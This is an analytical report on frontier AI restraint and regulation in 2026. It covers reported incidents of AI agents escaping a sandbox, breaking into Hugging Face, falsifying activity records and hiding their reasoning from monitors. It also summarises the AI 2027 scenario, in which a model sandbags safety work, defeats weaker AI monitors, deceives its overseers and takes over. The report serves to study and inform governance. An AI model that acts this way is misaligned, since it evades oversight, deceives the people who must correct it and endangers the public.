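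The claim about the lost lead comes from Amodei, and outsiders can't check it. But four months is a long time in this industry, and customers would have paid for the product. Among the publicly known cases, this is probably the best evidence that a frontier company will make a substantial sacrifice.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced further steps by Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the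 company would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7% after it announced the delay. It is encouraging that investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if caution lowered its share price.

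A model from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Lifland (2026), who gives this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic delayed a single training run and kept doing research, so its staff can keep finding better methods until January and then use them.

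The estimate covers only one of the questions that matter. Another is whether Anthropic will use the six weeks to improve its security, which is why it wanted the time, before there is a new model to steal. The delay will have gained more than three days' worth of safety if the company makes theft much harder, but will have achieved very little otherwise.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Lifland expects the wait to matter more than the training delay. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

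In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two results are not independent. The effect is small because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the most dangerous stage. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, six waits would add only $6 \times 14 = 84$ days.

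Amodei had argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 37 days is about a tenth of one year. Amodei fairly described the wait as an experiment and a first small step. It could still be useful practice, since a company that has never locked its researchers out of a new model will find it hard to do so in an emergency.

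### Safeguards on models inside the companies

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally, so it can still benefit from a model it has not released.

In a briefing that Gioino reported on 2 October, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned that companies often run internal models without key safeguards. Chan said that these models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He also doubted that the evaluations companies publish before a release reflect how they have actually used the model. Chan had just published a paper on the automation of AI research with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

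Both companies have admitted part of this. OpenAI said it intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies. But these admissions concern tests and do not show that staff routinely use unprotected models for everyday work. Chan did not name a specific case, and OpenAI did monitor most of its internal coding. There is a gap between internal and public safeguards, but its size is unclear.

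*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said they feared executives would put profit first.

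People who talk to a reporter anonymously are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the two companies employ thousands of people. The report is therefore good evidence that the concern exists, but not of how common it is. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases.

The report also describes a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it could make mismanagement harder to notice. Without a release to bring outside testers, customers and journalists into contact with a model, nearly everyone who knew about a problem would work for the developer. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

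### The employees' statement and the three dismissals

If outsiders see less, it matters more whether employees can speak. In July 2026 many spoke together in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, 394 of them from OpenAI. The signatories warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need, but did not call for a pause.

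Some signatories went further. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required companies to coordinate on slowing the race, and a colleague, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project. Neither company seems to have punished anyone for signing, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed too. But in the statement, the signatories asked governments to act and demanded no major sacrifice from employers, so the companies could easily tolerate it.

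Within three months, on 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang had helped run the programme that sets out arguments that a model is safe.

The three gave their side a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They said they had worked within the norms of the time, and that the abrupt dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR, or leaking concerns to a news site about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra models. They feared OpenAI would use the affair to limit what outside auditors could see.

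Forlini also reported what Korbak and Wang said OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company had told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

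OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or Hugging Face. It also denied firing the three researchers for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

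Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published the details. Companies need confidentiality rules, and safety staff can break them like anyone else. But whoever is right, other employees will talk to auditors less if they do not know which conversations could get them fired. Structural secrecy can grow this way even when nobody has ordered a cover-up. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating in writing what staff may tell METR and by letting someone independent review the three cases.

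The engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and called for a pause in AI development. Two months later, on the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its offices. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, cites several experts who believe both companies used the attention to present themselves as careful just when they needed investors. Such motives do not make a safety measure useless, but restraint that is also good publicity is weaker evidence of a company's character.

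### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Amodei opposes stopping AI development entirely because he thinks authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, and because the technology has great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Otherwise, he wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful methods are possible and others copy them. For example, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in it.

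The case for staying in the race can be put as a bet. In the discussion below StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter imagines a company that gives AI about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it, and perhaps 60% if a rival does. Suppose that the company has a one-in-three chance of winning, and that by competing it makes everyone hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by $d$ whoever wins. If it competes, the chance of a good outcome is

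$\frac{1}{3} \times 0.80 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.60 - d \approx 0.667 - d$.

If it withdraws, the chance is 0.60. Competing is therefore the better choice only if $d$ is less than about 6.7 percentage points. The argument depends on $d$, which nobody has measured. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Each company is also likely to think it is the careful one. If two rivals both give themselves 80% and each other 60%, both will race, even though at least one of them is wrong.

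The bet also compares only competing with withdrawing, so it gives no reason to reject a delay short enough to keep a company in the race. Amodei himself says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and was still among the leaders at the end of the year. Its experience suggests that companies have more room for caution than they usually admit, although a company with less money might not have recovered as well.

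A company that waits alone can give defenders time to prepare, but it cannot keep a capability out of the world for long. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first built Mythos.

Lifland accepts this but draws a different conclusion from Amodei's. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer of an agreement is serious, and then negotiating. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Häggström is more critical of partial measures and compares Amodei's plan to driving slightly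 slower through thick fog near the edge of a canyon.

The AI Futures Project's plan is riskier than it may look, because a pause that fails to persuade China would use up some of the lead that the plan later relies on. But the plan shows why a single company's restraint can matter even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives: it can make an agreement more believable. OpenAI representatives have told reporters that they have talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing, and each company would want to know that the others had really stopped.

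So far, AI companies would mostly have to take one another's word that they had slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The November delay is also hard for others to verify. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible but depends on employees feeling free to speak. Anthropic's outside evaluators may be able to see what the computers are doing, and Anthropic could let them publish what they find.

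## What governments could see and stop in 2025 and 2026

AI companies could decide how much restraint to show partly because governments had few ways to overrule them. In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff saw forbidden activity in late May 2026, and the company disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. During those eight weeks, no law clearly required OpenAI to tell any government.

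### California's reporting rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, even if nobody outside the company can use the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

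A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
- a model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
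- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the rule on deception could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's exemption is narrower. It covers deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Some agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. California could therefore have argued that OpenAI had to report the incident, but OpenAI could have replied that these attempts were too minor to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

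AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier AI laws. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien think the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in all three. They add that even a reportable incident would have produced little more than a summary. California's law, SB 53, asks for the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, why it qualifies as reportable, and whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't give the state power to halt a test.

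The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. The state can also seek this penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. But the company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among the protected recipients, so the law may not protect someone like Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over communications with METR.

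Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law is strong but the work isn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, and Wiener softened SB 53 after industry objections.

### Why European law may miss an unreleased model

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. These include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice that OpenAI signed also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and gives companies five days to report them. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission gained those powers only on 2 August 2026, about three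 weeks after the break-in.

The term "cybersecurity breach" describes what happened much better than anything in California's list. But the Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and it excludes models used only for research and development before that point. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. OpenAI never meant to release that model. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report what those agents did but not what the unreleased model did.

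California's law covers unreleased models but usually requires reporting only if someone is hurt. European law sets a lower threshold for harm but may not cover unreleased models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. In this case, definitions and scope also determined whether the incident had to be reported.

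Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, the EU postponed another part of the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first had been due in August 2026. High-risk systems include AI that helps run power and water supplies, and the duties include human oversight and reliability testing. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a fair reason for delay. The amendment did not remove the reporting duty for frontier models. But a similar break-in at a hospital or utility could kill people, and some hospitals and utilities will now install AI before the high-risk duties apply.

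### Two bills in Congress

The US government had no reporting rule of its own. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* describes a voluntary arrangement under which the government can get up to 30 days of early access to new models. Covino and colleagues want the White House to make clear that the arrangement applies when a company starts using a model internally, because otherwise the government might never review models that aren't released.

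Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties introduced two bills, according to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their models down. They would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, even if nobody was hurt. The secretary of homeland security could then order a shutdown.

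The bill would probably not have applied to OpenAI's incident, although it would be useful in a similar one, since OpenAI's staff needed until 29 July to find and stop the last running version of the model. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", though lawyers could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they entered Hugging Face's servers. It also covers only technology that companies offer to third parties, and OpenAI never offered the research model to any. The sponsors cited the incident in support of the bill, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the public knew that OpenAI was involved.

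The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is closer to what was needed after the incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would have to report a loss of control, with no mention of injury as a condition. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use and undergo a yearly outside audit. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend a model's development or internal use.

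| Rule | Highest civil penalty | Can the government halt a model? | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, by withdrawing it from the market | Probably not if the company never plans to release them |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $20 million per day | Yes, after an incident | Probably not |
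| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $10 million per violation per day | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act has two weaknesses. The first is that developers would choose their own verifiers, which could give the verifiers some of the same reasons to stay quiet that Boeing's delegated employees had. Under the bill, Congress's audit agency would report each year on the verifiers' independence. The second is that verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure major diseases could justify a great deal of danger by that standard.

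The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but if it were weak, California could not add stricter rules of its own.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed that bill as in committee. Two weeks later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

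Governments would also need staff who know how to use any new powers. The FAA had legal authority over every part of the 737 MAX, but it still approved the plane because its staff did not understand the software. In the US, the main federal office that tests frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which any administration could shrink or close because no law establishes it. In June a House committee advanced a separate bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

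### The inquiries

Several authorities began investigating after the break-in. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, and the attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Alabama and California. They also list a group of states acting together, but the evidence they cite is a letter about federal AI regulation, so the states may have taken a joint position rather than opened a joint investigation.

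These bodies can demand documents and testimony, so they could ask the questions that OpenAI excluded from the outside review, such as why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The FTC, which usually polices unfair or deceptive business practices, could check whether OpenAI's statements to customers about its safeguards were true. But an inquiry after a disaster cannot prevent it, and this one was possible only because Hugging Face caught the intruders and OpenAI came forward.

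Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted by Buie-Moltz, worries that punishment will make companies less willing to come forward, and thinks the worst result would be companies hiding flaws for fear of an automatic penalty or shutdown. OpenAI has published more about its incident than its rivals have about theirs. Other companies' lawyers may notice how many investigators it attracted, though OpenAI's breach was also more serious.

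His colleague Chris Parker suggests product recalls as a model, since they give companies reasons to admit a defect and penalize them for failing to act on it. For AI, that probably means requiring companies to report minor incidents and near misses, keeping most reports confidential, and saving the heaviest fines for companies that conceal something. The Kill Switch bill moves slightly in this direction by making voluntary disclosure a factor in setting a fine. No rule will help with events that go unnoticed by the company itself, as happened at OpenAI for more than a week in July.

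### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In the November essay announcing Anthropic's training delay, Dario Amodei set out what a federal law should require. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block training it judged too dangerous. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

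Inside evaluators would have made the biggest difference at OpenAI. Someone with a duty to report to the government might have heard about the escaping agents in May and asked why the tests were still running. The power to block training is more ambitious, and it would work only if officials could judge a training run before anyone knew what the model could do. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

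David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. Rules written by a market leader deserve suspicion, because a rich company can afford auditors and lawyers that a new rival can't. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has offered to write the rules. In June it proposed turning several state laws into a federal law that would override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

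The charge is weaker against the main parts of Amodei's plan. A limit on using much stronger models would affect the leading companies first, including Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. Congress can also exempt small companies, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Capture is more likely to happen because the government has too few experts of its own and so has to borrow the companies' staff, tests and definitions of acceptable risk, whoever proposed the law.

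### An incident channel with little in writing

No national law can stop a foreign developer, so the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement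 from the talks included this agreement. In 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Officials using an incident channel need to know what counts as an incident, who must call and how soon. Neither government has published answers. Unwritten understandings can still be useful, and early arms control talks were often vague.

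The channel also depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese hospital network instead of Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would have seen a large, skilled attack from the United States. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". If Beijing had called, American officials could have honestly denied responsibility, because even OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, but the denial would have sounded like a lie.

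A company's accident could become a military crisis because officials learned what had happened too late to explain it. This is probably the most serious way a slow or uninformed government could contribute to a catastrophe.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also fail by misusing power they already have. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and the military began using the company's Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

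Officials said they had no plans for either banned use, but that a private company should not be able to veto military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger.

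Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures because they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law, so Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts while that case continued. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

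The Pentagon had a reasonable point. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and an army can't rely on software whose supplier might object in the middle of a war. But the usual remedy is to end the contract and buy from someone else. Treating an American company as a potential saboteur for refusing to change its terms went much further, and it showed every other supplier that it might be punished for refusing too.

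That warning could matter in a crisis. Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes misreads orders, but commanders still want to let it choose targets. The developer's refusal to supply the model for that purpose would be one of the last safeguards left, and a company that has watched a rival lose its government business will be less willing to refuse.

The dispute also makes legitimate intervention harder to trust. Axios reported that in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take offline two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Mythos later returned in limited form with added safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the order as export controls that temporarily blocked access. The added safeguards suggest a real safety concern, and the episode shows that the government can stop a released model quickly.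 But export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, and the administration was already in court with Anthropic. Outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the administration was protecting the public or punishing the company.

Amodei's plan would give the power to block training to the government that had labelled his company a security risk nine months earlier. Whether that is wise depends largely on the limits Congress writes into the law. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company could ask the secretary of homeland security to reconsider a shutdown order, but the order would stay in force. A request left unanswered for five days would count as refused. The company could then go to court.

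The FRONTIER Act has stronger protections. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary of commerce made a new finding. Each order would have to state what the company must do to get it lifted, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. This puts the burden of proof on the government when it wants to stop a model, the opposite of SUBSAFE's approach. However, an order could take effect before the hearing, so the model would stay off during the dispute. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not stop the Pentagon from punishing a supplier on other grounds.

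## AI 2027: a written scenario of a company and a government racing

In 2026 governments argued about their power to stop a frontier model, but none is known to have faced the hardest case, which is deciding whether to switch off a model that does most of a leading company's research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a committee of ten that has to decide this while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and then what happens after each decision. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

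### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project led the work on AI 2027, which he wrote with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more readable. They started from the present and asked what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the decision-makers, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

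AI 2027 states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it recommends neither ending. Its authors wrote the catastrophic ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for a more hopeful path from the same starting point.

The title "AI 2027" suggests more confidence than its writers had. When they published the scenario in April 2025, 2027 was the year they thought most likely, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030. The writers considered the forecast much firmer up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and thought progress during 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than they described.

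### Automation, secrecy and a theft

OpenBrain, an invented American company, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on models that help with AI research, because a company that automates its own research can outpace the others. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps staff improve training methods 50% faster than they could without AI. Each model then helps to build the next. Progress reaches three times the normal pace with Agent-2 in January 2027, ten times with Agent-3 by June, and about 50 times with Agent-4 in September.

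The second decision is to keep the strongest models inside the company. The safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain therefore does not release it, which looks responsible, but continues to use it for research. Only a small group of staff and a few dozen American officials know what it can do. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the British learn nothing about Agent-2.

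OpenBrain's secrecy keeps information from potential critics but not from China, which has had spies inside the company for years. The company's security staff know its defences are too weak to stop a foreign government, but they mostly can't impose rules that would slow research. In February 2027, just after the White House demands better security, China uses an insider's access to copy Agent-2's weights in less than two hours. The theft then becomes an argument for racing harder, although OpenBrain had made the theft easier by putting research speed ahead of security.

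### Weaker models as guards

In March OpenBrain lets its models reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. This "neuralese" can pass over 1,000 times more information from one step of thinking to the next, which makes Agent-3 far more capable. But staff can no longer read the model's reasoning and have to ask it for a summary. AI 2027 calls this a crucial step, and says the story would be much more hopeful if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in plain English.

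By April, members of the safety team disagree about what Agent-3 is trying to do and have no way to check. The prevailing view in the company is that its methods seem to work, so "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying". Thiokol's engineers faced the same demand the night before *Challenger* launched. In May the government requires security clearances for OpenBrain's staff, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety concerns lose their positions because managers fear they might talk to the press.

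People cannot check the work of hundreds of thousands of copies of a model, so Agent-2 watches Agent-3, and Agent-3 later watches Agent-4. This oversight gradually fails. Agent-3 cannot read Agent-4's neuralese, and Agent-4 can predict which results Agent-3 will judge to be good. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, so the model helps run the defences that are supposed to contain it.

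Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. It plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's.

The evidence of this is suggestive but not conclusive. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to do it badly. Tools that look for deception inside the model also raise alarms, but they have given false alarms before. The safety researchers write a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3 until they understand what is happening. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because Agent-4 produces a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a four-week pause would lose them four years of progress at the old pace.

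In October someone leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to end all use of Agent-4. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and the chief executive offers a compromise in which work continues at nearly full speed with extra safety training and monitoring.

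This case differs from structural secrecy because everyone on the committee has heard the warning. They have to weigh an uncertain danger from the model against a visible one from China, and they stand to lose a great deal of power if the project slows. Earlier decisions make this one especially hard. The committee would have better evidence if OpenBrain had kept the models' reasoning readable, and probably a longer lead if it had protected Agent-2.

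### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains the model until the warning signs disappear, and takes this as proof that the problem is gone. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives the committee the evidence its members want to see, and gains more freedom each time. In November a frightened Chinese government offers major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders tell the president there is no reason to stop while they are winning.

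During 2028, Agent-5 advises politicians and generals, runs much of the economy and directs the construction of robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to replace both AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to guarantee peace but serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

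In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, then brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, about five times the expertise it had. They put the same questions to isolated copies, which contradict one another because they cannot coordinate their answers. This finally convinces the leaders to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain builds a new model, Safer-1, that reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is misaligned too, but the team can see how. By January 2028, the team has used it to develop an aligned successor.

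The endings differ in three decisions: to slow down, to let outsiders examine the model, and to accept a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Voting to slow down would have achieved little without the other two, because leaders who still relied on the same small team might have accepted the same quick fixes.

The hopeful ending also needs a lot of luck. The new team takes about three months to solve a problem that no one had been able to solve before. The president then chooses to race China again. In April 2028 OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence, and some of the safety team beg for more time to check it but don't get any. The AIs have written most of the evidence that it is safe. This is close to the gamble that kills everyone in the other ending, but here the model happens to be aligned.

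In 2028, the two futures look almost the same to ordinary people. In both, the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and politicians advised by AI are generous to people who have lost their jobs. Someone judging the decision by that year's results would conclude that both committees had chosen well.

### A good outcome that depends on a few people

Even the better ending leaves enormous power with the Oversight Committee. After the slowdown, the president uses the Defense Production Act to merge the leading American AI companies into OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The committee grows to between five and ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, including the president. Every change to the document that sets the AI's goals needs the committee's approval.

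Some committee members privately imagine taking over the world. As safeguards, each member can read the others' conversations with the AI, and researchers can now detect hidden loyalties in a model. Before the 2028 election the committee gives both parties equal help from the AI, partly out of idealism and partly because members fear that someone would expose any favoritism. But it also releases a version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. By about 2030 the United States controls a world government, with a tiny group in charge of the AI behind it.

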